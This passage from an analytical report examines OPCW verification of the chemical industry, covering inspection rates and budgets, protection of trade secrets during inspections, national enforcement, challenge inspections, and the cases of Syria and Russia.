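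An authority can rehearse the rest by visiting the plant beforehand, reading the draft briefing and walking the route that the inspectors are likely to take. But it can do this only for companies that might be chosen soon, and it can't predict which ones the draw will select. Rehearsal is worthwhile for Schedule 2 plants, whose operators can expect regular visits and have only two days to prepare. For OCPFs, an authority with hundreds of sites may be able to justify only a short written guide and a list of telephone numbers.

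In 2024 the member states discussed lengthening the notice period. More time would help authorities that struggle to find escorts or arrange travel, but it would also give a dishonest company longer to clean its equipment. The case for longer notice is stronger for sites in remote or dangerous areas than for a factory an hour from a capital city.

### What inspectors found in 2024

The OPCW carried out all 200 industry inspections that its members had approved for 2024. They took 2,223 inspector-days.

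| Category | Inspections | Sites open to inspection | Average gap at this rate | Inspector-days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 28 | 2.5 years | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 229 | 5.5 years | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 374 | 37 years | 10 |
| OCPF | 137 | 4,441 | 32 years | 8 |

The average gap in years between inspections of a site is the number of sites divided by the number of inspections per year. This is a simplification because the OPCW does not select sites evenly. New Schedule 2 plants must receive a first visit, riskier ones receive more visits, and an OCPF's chance of selection depends on its country and its history. The list of sites also changes from year to year.

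Still, the figures allow a rough estimate of a typical OCPF's chance of inspection. If every site had the same chance each year, 137 in 4,441 or about 3.1 per cent, the probability of a site going ten years without an inspection would be 0.969^10, or about 73 per cent. After 32 years, more than a third of the sites would still be uninspected. The real share would be somewhat lower because the draw favours sites that inspectors have not yet visited.

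A government that used one declared OCPF for a short weapons campaign would therefore face a small risk of a routine inspection. The risk grows with the number of plants and years. For ten plants operating for five years, the same calculation gives a probability of about 79 per cent that inspectors would visit at least one. The inspectors would still have to recognise the weapons work, and the government would have had five days to prepare for their visit.

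In 2024 the inspectors recorded no uncertainties, meaning doubts serious enough to enter the formal process for resolving them. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108, more than half of the total, the inspectors recommended that the state give fuller information in its declarations. Routine inspection therefore looks mainly like an audit of national authorities, which has some value because the OPCW depends on their declarations for nearly everything else it does.

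The inspection record is weaker evidence that no declared plant was helping to make weapons. Inspectors saw about 3 per cent of the OCPFs and used sampling and analysis in only six of the 200 inspections. They had done so 11 times each in 2015 and 2016, but the number had fallen to six by 2019, before the pandemic, and they did no sampling in 2021 or 2022. The OPCW completed all six sampling missions it planned for 2025. Without a sample, inspectors can check whether the equipment and records fit the company's account, but they have no chemical test of what was in the reactor.

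Even occasional sampling can be useful, because a company that expects it has to worry about traces it cannot see. But with sampling done only six times a year, the chance of facing it is small. If it were spread evenly across all inspections, a company would have a 3 per cent chance of being sampled during an inspection, and the inspection is itself unlikely.

### From 241 inspections to 80 and back

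The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections each year from 2015 to 2019. The pandemic cut the number to 82 in 2020 and 80 in 2021. Inspections recovered to 160 in 2022, 196 in 2023 and 200 in 2024.

The OPCW again carried out 200 inspections in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Schedule 2 inspections rose from 42 to 49 and OCPF inspections fell from 137 to 130, while the other two categories stayed the same. Inspectors visited 39 countries, about half of the 80 that had sites open to inspection at the end of 2024.

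In November 2025, OPCW members approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. By 10 March 2026 inspectors had completed 45, slightly ahead of an even pace for the year. But the Director-General warned that the OPCW might not be able to complete the plan, citing worsening security, higher travel costs and restrictions in several countries.

The OPCW's (2025) budget decision allots €82.9 million to the whole organisation for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. Dividing the verification budget by the 210 industry inspections gives about €158,000 per inspection. That overstates the cost considerably, because the verification budget also pays for other work, such as inspections of old and abandoned chemical weapons. The verification budget rises by about €963,000 in 2027, when the plan adds 31 industry inspections. If nothing else in that budget changed, each extra inspection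 would cost about €31,000.

An extra inspection can be fairly cheap because inspectors often visit several plants on one trip. In 2024 the OPCW ran 54 of these sequential missions, 42 within a single country and 12 across borders. These missions save on travel but need the host's cooperation. When the US Commerce Department refused in 2000 to support two industrial inspections within a week of each other, it ruled out most of the savings.

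OPCW members' annual contributions pay for industry inspections, whereas a state reimburses the OPCW for checks on its own chemical weapons and weapons factories. Sharing the cost of industry inspections gives a government one less reason to resist them, but it also leaves the inspections exposed to funding shortfalls when a large contributor pays late.

### Who should receive the inspections

India opposed the lower number of inspections for 2026. In October 2025 the Indian delegation's *Administrative and Financial Matters* argued that the OPCW could afford 241 inspections without raising its budget in cash terms, and that this would merely restore the earlier level. A month later the delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* proposed covering any shortfall in 2027 with money left over from 2024, and asked for savings in administration. The UK government's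 *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties* also welcomed the planned return to 241, and Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* repeated Britain's support in March 2026.

Members find it easier to agree on the total number of inspections than on how to divide them. India, China, Iran and other developing countries have long argued that inspections should follow the order of the schedules, with the most dangerous chemicals first. The United States and several European governments have put more weight on OCPFs, because a government could cheat at a plant that handles no listed chemicals. The current division does not fully satisfy the first group, since at the 2024 rate inspectors visit an OCPF slightly more often than a Schedule 3 plant.

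Both sides have a reasonable case. One Schedule 2 inspection takes about as much inspector time as two OCPF inspections. If the OPCW had spent all its 2024 OCPF inspection time on Schedule 2 plants instead, it could have inspected each one at a rate of about once every two years. But it would then have inspected no OCPFs, and any government could have misused one without risking a routine inspection. It therefore makes sense to keep some inspections in every category. The exact proportions are harder to defend, because routine inspections have produced so few serious findings that nobody can say which category yields more of them.

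The division also determines which countries bear the burden of inspection. In 2024, all 80 states with inspectable sites had OCPFs, but only 24 had Schedule 2 plants open to inspection. Shifting inspections from OCPFs to Schedule 2 plants would therefore concentrate them in fewer countries.

Within the OCPF category, members can measure fairness by plant or by country. If one state has 10 sites and another has 1,000, giving every site an equal chance of selection would send about one inspection in a hundred to the first state. Dividing inspections equally between the two states would send it half, and inspectors would soon be returning to the same few factories. The treaty requires geographical fairness but does not specify which kind, so some members will object to any formula the Secretariat chooses. In 2024 members were still consulting on how well OCPF selection was working and how to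 assess risk at Schedule 2 plants.

### The cash crisis of November 2026

In November 2025, the members decided to treat the 2027 budget as preliminary and called for a review of the OPCW's finances in 2026. Late contributions had forced the Secretariat to use all of the OPCW's emergency reserve the month before, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). The reserve covers about five weeks of work at best.

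A year later the shortage was worse. On 23 November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the members' annual conference that a quarter of the year's budget was missing. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) attributes this largely to the United States' failure to pay its full contribution, and reports that the OPCW might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria.

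The shortfall was about €20 million, according to *禁止化学武器组织总干事：财务陷入困境 可能自12月1日起暂停部分工作* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Dallafior said that she had told every part of the Secretariat to suspend operations from 1 December and review its plans for 2027, and that only early payment of the arrears could prevent the suspension. The 241 inspections planned for 2027 are therefore in doubt, even if the members keep that number in the revised budget. The shortfall is more than 20 times what the 2027 budget adds for verification, so cutting the 31 extra inspections would not close it.

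## Protecting trade secrets during declarations and inspections

Inspectors who check a plant for weapons work also see much of what its competitors would like to know. The United States tested this risk during its third trial inspection, at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana. A Monsanto engineer who had never worked at the plant joined the team to act as a spy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), he learned enough from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. A real inspector would probably learn less, because the engineer had two and a half days, no inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues.

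### What a chemical company has to hide

A plant's secrets include its catalysts (which speed up reactions), prices and capacity, as well as the reaction conditions and customer lists that worried companies during the treaty talks. A rival that knows a plant's capacity can work out how much more the company could sell. Companies often keep such knowledge secret instead of patenting it, because a patent application makes public how the invention works. Small firms that depend on doing one reaction better than anyone else have the most to lose. Someone who steals a chemical process still needs a plant to use it, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights (the numbers that training produces) needs only computers to run the model.

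A company's declaration can reveal its output and capacity before any inspector arrives. Figures that may seem harmless alone can reveal more when combined with other information. A study for the American chemical industry's trade association found that a trained engineer could work out a secret process this way from data reported to US regulators. Some companies were already getting competitors' reports by hiring law firms or consultants to request them.

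During an inspection, drum labels can reveal suppliers and the purity of raw materials, and a control panel may show the exact reaction conditions. Residue in a valve can contain traces of other products made in the same equipment. Someone could also steal the inspectors' notes and reports, or send them to the wrong person.

### Limits on files and staff

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* allows the OPCW to demand only the minimum information it needs. Inspectors may not record information they come across that is unrelated to compliance. Sensitive drawings can stay locked up at the plant, where inspectors can compare them with the actual pipes and consult them again on the next visit.

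The annex lets each member state see what the others declare, so that it can judge whether they are complying. In 2025 the OPCW sent redacted declarations to 35 states through its encrypted channel, SIX, according to its *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2026). A company's figures may therefore reach the government of a country where its competitors are based, and that government must then keep them secret.

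In its confidentiality policy, the OPCW (2017) sorts sensitive information into three levels.

| Level | Possible harm from disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Some harm to a state, a company or the treaty | Routine letters, general reports on verification |
| Protected | Substantial damage | Inspection reports, facility agreements |
| Highly Protected | Serious damage | Samples, site photographs, process conditions, customer lists |

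The state chooses the classification level for the information it supplies, and declarations can fall under any of the three levels. Staff need written permission to see Highly Protected material, and the OPCW numbers every copy. The labels determine how people must handle and protect a document, while a separate need-to-know rule governs who may read it. Neither the labels nor this rule limits what inspectors may check. The policy also forbids states from using a label to hide a violation.

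OPCW employees sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the treaty's ban on disclosure has no end date. The OPCW must notify a state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to confidential information about that state. These rules limit whom inspectors can share information with, but don't restrict what they can ask or see at a plant.

The people best qualified to inspect chemical plants often come from the chemical industry and may want to return to it. Some analysts therefore wanted to bar inspectors from industry jobs for five years after they left the inspectorate, and OTA suggested offering them permanent careers. The OPCW instead limits most staff to about seven years of service, so many inspectors will need another employer.

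### Limits inside the plant

In a facility agreement, the OPCW and the state set out in writing how inspectors will work at a particular site. The agreement covers which areas they can enter, which records they can read, where they can take samples and where the plant will store confidential papers. Inspectors can still check declared quantities, and they can ask to see other parts of the site if something is unclear. But an overly detailed agreement could show a dishonest company where inspectors are least likely to look.

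Managed access lets the host cover equipment, remove papers, switch off screens or admit only one inspector to a room. The treaty's detailed rules on managed access apply to challenge inspections and to other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). At other plants, the Confidentiality Annex gives the state a general right to protect secrets, provided it still shows that it is complying. A piece of tape over a gauge may protect a secret as well as a more expensive, specially built screen, and inspectors can still see what the gauge is attached to.

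The host can also ask inspectors to test samples only for chemicals covered by the treaty. A "blinded" instrument compares the sample with the reference library and reports only the matches, so inspectors can check whether a listed chemical is present without learning the plant's recipe. But matches are often uncertain, and a chemist may need to see the hidden data to judge them. A new poison missing from the library would produce no match, although the full data might make a chemist suspicious.

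If a sample has to go to an outside laboratory, the laboratory must sign a secrecy agreement and later account for the sample. The OPCW treats dust on inspectors' clothes as a possible source of secrets, so a plant can ask inspectors to change clothes or clean their equipment. As a last resort, the plant can keep the equipment. Plant staff take any photographs, and the inspectors check that each one shows what they asked for. This lets inspectors document a suspicious pipe without photographing everything around it.

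### A covered control panel

Suppose inspectors visit an OCPF that makes 400 tonnes a year of a pesticide ingredient containing phosphorus. The control panel shows the temperature and the rate at which each raw material enters the reactor. A competitor could use these readings to copy the process, so the manager puts a screen around the panel that lets the operators see it but not the inspectors.

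On the tour, inspectors can still check the ventilation and waste treatment for signs of Schedule 1 production. A plant making nerve agent would normally need much stronger worker protection than one making an ordinary pesticide ingredient, so if the inspected plant has that level of protection, someone has to explain why.

The manager next offers purchase records, with suppliers' names covered, but gives the year's use of the main raw material only as "300 to 350 tonnes", because the exact figure would reveal the yield. However, 50 tonnes could go missing and the total could still fall within that range. A reasonable compromise would be to let the inspectors pick one month and see its exact figures, without taking a copy away.

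Finally, a plant employee takes a sample from the reactor outlet, and a blinded instrument finds no scheduled chemical. This shows what the reactor contains that day. To check earlier production, the inspectors can ask for the batch log with the temperatures covered but the dates and product names visible. If the log shows two weeks with no production, they can ask about cleaning or repairs during that time.

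This evidence could make up for the covered panel, because a company that was cheating would have to falsify several records consistently. It would not prove that the plant had never made a weapons agent. If the manager also refused to provide the records, the log and the sample, the inspectors would have little evidence and could report that they had been unable to resolve their doubts. The company can often choose how to show that it complies, but it cannot withhold all evidence on the grounds of secrecy.

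### When a secret gets out

If a state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate. Penalties can include disciplinary action and, in serious cases, the loss of an employee's immunity from prosecution. Removing immunity works only if a country where the person can be arrested is willing to prosecute. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) also warned that governments could falsely accuse honest inspectors of spying to intimidate them.

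A state dissatisfied with the investigation can take the case to the Confidentiality Commission, which has 20 members, four from each region. They serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, according to the OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025). The Commission first tries to mediate. If that fails, it can only make recommendations, unless two states have agreed in advance to accept its ruling. A leak gives the state no right to cancel the inspectors' findings about the plant.

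Companies cannot take a case to the Commission themselves, and the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff. A company therefore has little chance of a remedy from the OPCW if its government does not want a dispute. The US Congress partly addressed this problem in the 1998 implementing act, which lets companies sue the US government for wrongs committed by international inspectors. The act also protects companies' confidential reports from requests under the Freedom of Information Act.

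### Warrants, samples and the President's veto

The US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. If a company refuses a routine inspection, the Commerce Department intends to ask a judge for an administrative warrant, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999). Officials must show that the site is subject to inspection and that the OPCW selected it properly, but they don't need evidence of wrongdoing. They must also work quickly, because a Schedule 2 plant gets only 48 hours' notice.

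A challenge inspection of a private site needs a criminal search warrant if the owner refuses entry. To get one, officials must show probable cause, which could be difficult if the accusing government will not share its intelligence. The treaty lets a state take its constitutional limits into account in a challenge inspection, but the state must then make every reasonable effort to show compliance in another way.

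American law also forbids sending samples from inspections to laboratories abroad. The Senate made this a condition of approving the treaty in 1997, because an analysis could reveal the recipe of a commercial product. Inspectors can still test samples at the plant or send them to OPCW-approved laboratories in the United States. But under the treaty the Director-General chooses the laboratories, and other governments might distrust results that come only from laboratories in the inspected country.

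Managed access protects secrets while still giving inspectors something to check. The President's power to refuse an inspection on national security grounds goes further, because a complete refusal might leave inspectors unable to establish anything about the site.

Critics argue that these provisions invite other states to copy them. If every state adopted the sample rule and kept its samples at home, at least 188 of the 193 members could not meet the treaty's requirement that at least two approved laboratories analyse any sample that leaves the site. The 30 laboratories approved for environmental samples at the end of 2024 were spread over 25 countries, so at most five countries could have had two or more. India later adopted a narrower power to refuse inspections than the American one, although this does not show that it copied the idea.

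Defenders of the provisions reply that the Senate might have rejected the treaty without them. This is plausible, since the treaty passed with only seven more votes than it needed. They can also argue that the provisions have done little harm in practice, since inspectors rarely take samples at commercial plants and there is no public record of a president using the veto.

The warrants are the easiest of the three to justify, because they give inspectors a legal way in when an owner refuses entry. The sample rule is harder to justify, because it would make outside analysis almost impossible if other countries adopted it. The veto is the hardest to justify, because the treaty contains no such exception and a government with something to hide could claim the same one.

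### The record of leaks

The best-known confidentiality breaches at the OPCW concerned its investigations in Syria and did not involve commercial secrets. In 2019, internal documents about its inquiry into the 2018 attack in the Syrian town of Douma appeared online. Investigators appointed by the OPCW concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors had broken confidentiality rules. Both had disagreed with how the organisation handled the inquiry, and their supporters regarded them as whistle-blowers. The case shows that secrecy agreements may not stop people who believe they have a good reason to break them.

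Outsiders have also targeted the OPCW. In April 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them trying to hack the OPCW's wireless network from a parked car. In 2024 the OPCW was still facing sophisticated phishing and malware attacks aimed at particular employees. Member states have also mishandled confidential information, though recorded errors fell from 25 in 2023 to 10 in 2024, after the OPCW gave national authorities more training.

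There is no well-known case of a company losing a trade secret through an OPCW inspection, and no public record of a dispute reaching the Confidentiality Commission. This suggests that inspections have not caused the large, obvious losses that companies once feared, but it is weaker evidence about smaller thefts. A company might notice a theft only when a competitor began selling the same product more cheaply, and even then struggle to prove where the information came from. It might also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers, and the OPCW keeps its investigations confidential.

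OTA argued that competitors have easier ways to steal secrets, such as bribing an employee. It cited a 1992 survey in which eight of 11 American chemical companies reported attempts to take their confidential information. Current or former employees were involved in 37 per cent of the incidents. The survey supports the argument, although companies that had suffered thefts were probably more likely to answer.

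When the US government drafted its rules for industry in 1999, it received comments from 18 respondents. Some asked which chemicals and sites the rules covered. One wanted a registry number for every scheduled chemical, and the Bureau of Export Administration replied that there were at least 25,000. The Commerce Department has since invited comments each year on whether the treaty's limits on Schedule 1 chemicals are hurting American business. Companies can use this to raise complaints, but the question isn't about trade secrets, so a lack of complaints would be little evidence that those are protected.

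### Spending on security

The OPCW has spent some of its recent security budget on its headquarters, which protesters broke into in December 2021. By the end of 2024 it had rebuilt the entrance lobby, but it estimated that meeting the United Nations' minimum standards for physical security would cost another €6 million. The revised budget for 2025 moved €3 million into a fund for cybersecurity, business continuity and building security, to pay for a new guard house and main gates. The other €3 million was for a perimeter fence and an intruder detection system, and the Netherlands agreed to contribute €1 million of it.

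In 2024 the OPCW also installed software to control and monitor the accounts with the widest access to its computers. Gates cannot prevent the misuse of such an account, which could expose the declarations of many companies at once.

National authorities can reduce the risk further by sending declarations through SIX instead of by diplomatic courier. According to the OPCW, 69 states had registered to use it by 21 April 2026, and 42 of the 72 annual declarations received by then had come through it. The system protects a declaration only on its way to The Hague. Before that, the national authority holds the company's figures in its own files and has to protect them itself.

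## How well the system has kept firms and states in compliance

Companies declare their figures and admit inspectors partly because national law punishes those that refuse. The Convention has separate procedures for states, ranging from a written question to a referral to the UN Security Council. Governments have seldom used the harsher measures against companies or states.

### Penalties for companies

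In the United States, BIS's *Part 719*, the enforcement chapter of the regulations, sets civil penalties of up to $25,000 for a company that wilfully refuses or obstructs an inspection and up to $5,000 for one that wilfully fails to keep a record or file a report. Each day of refusal counts as a separate violation. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximums to $48,119 and $9,624 by 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2025). A criminal court can add up to a year in prison.

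At the adjusted rate, a company that turned inspectors away for ten days could face a penalty of about $480,000. The penalty for a missing declaration could be less than $10,000, which a large producer would hardly notice. Hosting an inspection as demanding as the French trial of 1989 would have cost more than that smaller penalty.

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 sets a fine for anyone who ignores an official demand for information without a reasonable excuse, and up to two years in prison for knowingly giving a false answer. Britain and the United States both punish weapons offences far more severely. The maximum sentence for making or using a chemical weapon is life in prison in Britain, and death in the United States if the weapon kills somebody.

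Governments appear to rarely impose penalties for reporting failures. There is no well-known case of an American company paying a fine for a missing declaration or a refused inspection. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) mentions no penalties or prosecutions, though it may have left them out.

Penalties can be rare even when enforcement is strong. Most faulty declarations are probably honest mistakes, which the American rules do not punish, and an authority that wants companies to report their errors has good reason to correct them quietly. But nobody outside the national authorities can tell whether companies comply because they fear the penalties or because filling in the form is easy.

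### Bond v. United States

American prosecutors have used the ban on chemical weapons mostly against individuals. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Starting in November 2006, she spread two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times over about seven months. She had taken one, an arsenic compound, from her employer, a chemical manufacturer, and bought the other online. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

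The wording of the law supported the prosecutors. Congress had copied the treaty's broad definition of a toxic chemical, and revenge did not fall under the law's exemption for peaceful purposes. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014) all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the conviction could not stand. Six held that the law did not reach an ordinary local assault, because Congress had not clearly said that it meant to take over such crimes from the states. The other three thought the law plainly covered Bond's conduct but that Congress had no constitutional power to pass it in that form.

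Prosecutors can still use the provision against attacks that endanger many people. In 2015 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Todd Fries, who had set off a home-made chlorine bomb in a driveway in Arizona and forced the neighbours to evacuate. It is now unclear whether the law covers attacks that are more serious than a burned thumb but less serious than one that forces a street to evacuate.

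The ruling in Bond v. United States left the American criminal ban on chemical weapons narrower than the treaty's definition, which would cover the poisons Bond used. The gap does little practical harm, because state laws against assault and murder cover the same acts.

The judgment did not address declarations or inspections. The majority avoided deciding whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack. A ruling against Congress on that point might have encouraged companies to challenge other parts of the implementing act, although Congress's power over interstate commerce would probably have protected the rules for industry.

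### Belgian isopropanol for Syria

The best-known recent case against companies began with Belgian customs. Between 2014 and 2016, three Flemish firms, AAE Chemie Trading, Anex Customs and Danmar Logistics, shipped 168 tonnes of isopropanol to Syria and Lebanon, along with acetone and other solvents. Isopropanol is a common alcohol in paints and cleaning products, and is also used to make sarin. Syria had declared about 120 tonnes of it as part of its weapons programme and destroyed it in 2014, around the time the Belgian shipments began.

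Since 2013 the European Union had required a licence to export highly concentrated isopropanol to Syria, and the firms had not obtained one. In February 2019 an Antwerp court fined the firms and gave two managers suspended prison sentences. The firms said they had not known about the rule, and customs had let the shipments leave for more than two years. Nobody has shown that any of the isopropanol went into a weapon.

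Isopropanol is not on any of the Convention's schedules. A large producer has to declare its plant, but no government has to report the trade, so the OPCW's comparison of import and export figures could not have revealed these shipments. The general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals, but a prosecutor relying on it would have had to show that somebody meant the isopropanol for weapons. Under the EU rule, the prosecutor only had to show that the firms had no licence.

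The case is therefore stronger evidence for the value of targeted export controls than for that of the Convention's declarations. Syrian Archive, a group that collects evidence on the war, found the shipments in public trade statistics and helped to publicise the case in 2018. A national authority could have run the same search if its job had included monitoring unlisted chemicals bound for a country with a recent weapons programme.

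### From a question to the Security Council

A state that suspects another of breaking the treaty should first try to settle the matter by asking questions, where possible, but it may request a challenge inspection without doing so.

| Measure | How it works | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request for clarification | One state puts questions to another | Answer due within 10 days |
| Request through the Executive Council | The Council forwards the questions and can ask for a group of experts | Answer due within 10 days |
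| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit any site the accuser names, unless three quarters of the Council object | The Council has 12 hours to object; inspectors must get access within 108 hours of reaching the country |
| Request to put things right | The Council tells the state what it must do | The Council sets the deadline |
| Suspension of rights | The Conference takes away rights such as voting | None |
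| Referral to the United Nations | The Council or the Conference sends grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council | None |

Only the UN Security Council can order sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. The Council warned Syria in 2013 that it would act if the country broke its promises on chemical weapons, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. In November 2017 Russia also blocked the renewal of the joint UN and OPCW team that identified who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The OPCW's members gave that job to the organization's Technical Secretariat in June 2018, by majority vote.

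### Why no state has asked for a challenge inspection

Negotiators in the 1980s regarded inspections on demand as the treaty's main protection against a secret programme. The OPCW has held practice inspections with its members, but no State Party is known to have requested a real one since the Convention took effect almost 30 years ago, even though the US State Department has publicly judged Iran, Myanmar, Russia and Syria to be in breach of it.

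A state that requests an inspection of another takes a considerable risk. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim that the OPCW has cleared it, and the next accusation will be harder to believe. The failed search for Iraqi weapons after the 2003 invasion made this danger obvious. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site, and may face a retaliatory request to inspect one of its own military bases. If its own request was abusive, the Executive Council can consider making it pay for the inspection.

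The timetable also helps a state that has prepared to cheat. Inspectors give 12 hours' notice and may then wait up to 108 hours, so the state can have as long as five days before they enter the site. They can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime and may later find chemical traces, but a small laboratory could move its most incriminating material within hours of the first warning.

Governments have also found alternatives to challenge inspections. A state can invite OPCW experts to take samples after an attack, as Britain and Germany did following Novichok poisonings. For Syria, a special decision in 2013 let the OPCW visit sites that other members named, so they had less need of a challenge inspection there. Using the procedure for the first time also looks more hostile the longer it goes unused.

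In a statement to members that the OPCW published in 2026, its Director-General said that allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war were of serious concern, but that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for further work. He added that the Secretariat had "no authority to act on its own initiative" in such a case.

Challenge inspections may still deter some violations, since a government planning a violation cannot be sure that its rivals will never request an inspection. But no state has requested one in three decades, so the government could reasonably judge the risk to be small.

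### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia helped negotiate Syria's accession as an alternative. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Other countries removed the chemicals in 2014 and destroyed them, and the OPCW verified the destruction of every declared production facility.

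The Secretariat soon found gaps in Syria's declaration. In April 2014 its Director-General set up a group to question the Syrian national authority's experts. According to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* page, the group made 25 visits to Syria, held more than 150 technical meetings and collected more than 160 samples. Under this pressure, Syria acknowledged another production facility, four more research sites, several thousand undeclared munitions and work on five undeclared agents. By October 2024 it had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR, 2026).

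Each amendment to Syria's declaration showed that the earlier version had been incomplete, without establishing that the new one was complete. According to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab affairs, Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü complained in 2016 that many of Syria's answers were "not scientifically or technically plausible". The team eventually identified 26 outstanding issues, and only seven were ever resolved.

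The Assad government presented the dispute as a technical one. In a statement circulated by the OPCW (2022), the government said that the team's role was to assist Syria, not to investigate it, and that some of the issues came from different scientific interpretations. Syria refused a visa to the team's lead expert, which delayed the next round of talks. In a further statement, published by the OPCW (2023), the government denied obstructing that round and said that it had cooperated in good faith for nine years.

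Meanwhile, chemical attacks in Syria continued. In April 2020, OPCW investigators concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. If Syria had sarin in 2017, either its declaration or its destruction of the stockpile must have been incomplete.

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind those attacks, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the outstanding issues. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. This was the first time the OPCW had suspended a member's rights. Abdulghany (2026), in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, notes that Syria could still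 attend meetings and that all its obligations remained in force. The Assad government probably regarded the penalty as minor compared with losing a weapon it was using in a civil war.

### What came out after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's Director-General visited Damascus in February 2025, and the new government promised to cooperate. In October it told the OPCW that it had set up a new national authority. The Executive Council's decision *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025) referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the former government.

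During the years of talks under Assad, the assessment team obtained a little more than 100 documents from Syria. The new authority handed over 50,000 pages in January 2026 and another 7,500 in March. Interviews with former weapons experts supported the OPCW's earlier view that Syria had hidden part of its programme, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026). The OPCW now had information on more than 100 locations that might have been involved, beyond the 26 that Assad's government had declared.

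The new authority had serious weaknesses too. In August 2025 former experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked the authority to keep them safe, but security problems delayed a visit until 27 January 2026. When the inspectors arrived, officials said the cylinders were gone and they did not know where. The next day they said somebody had removed the cylinders on 24 December and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. The inspectors found parts there that might have come from the cylinders. Syria's army opened an investigation, but the OPCW may never be able to establish what the cylinders contained.

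Regional fighting forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria on 17 March. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that they resumed work in April and that in May a team found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, as well as chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. France told the UN Security Council that the find was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. According to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*, Russia accused the OPCW of rushing to assign blame.

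On 15 June Syria amended its declaration to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights, including its vote, by consensus on a proposal with 67 sponsors. Taha (2026), in *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, reports that the OPCW cited a "significant change in circumstances".

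Syria had not met the original conditions for regaining its vote, since 19 of the 26 issues remained open. The Conference had removed this obstacle in November 2025 by letting the Council take progress into account. There was a good case for this, because the new government had opened sites and archives that its predecessor had kept closed, and continuing to punish it would have given it less reason to keep cooperating. The drawback is that another suspended state could ask for the same treatment before it has met its conditions, although the members confined the exception to Syria.

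In August an OPCW team verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the Security Council's 3 September meeting, records this as the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. The bombs were empty, so most of the harder work remains. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts his country will ever make a completely accurate declaration. He cited Israeli air strikes as one reason. Israel bombed known chemical weapons sites after Assad fell, saying it wanted to keep the weapons from radicals, but the strikes may also have destroyed evidence.

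### Russia and the poisonings

Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile of any member, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that it had destroyed them all. Less than six months later, a Novichok nerve agent poisoned Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury. It later killed Dawn Sturgess, a local woman who sprayed herself with it from a discarded perfume bottle. Another Novichok poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020. Russia, which has never declared a Novichok programme, denied responsibility for both attacks.

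OPCW experts helped to identify the poison in each case, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. In October 2021, 45 states formally questioned Russia about Navalny's poisoning under the clarification procedure. Russia replied within the time limit, mainly with questions of its own, and none of the 45 then requested a challenge inspection. Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council in the November 2023 election. This punishment did not require a finding of guilt.

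Alexei Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in South American frogs. It is more toxic than the nerve agent VX, but it is not on the convention's schedules.

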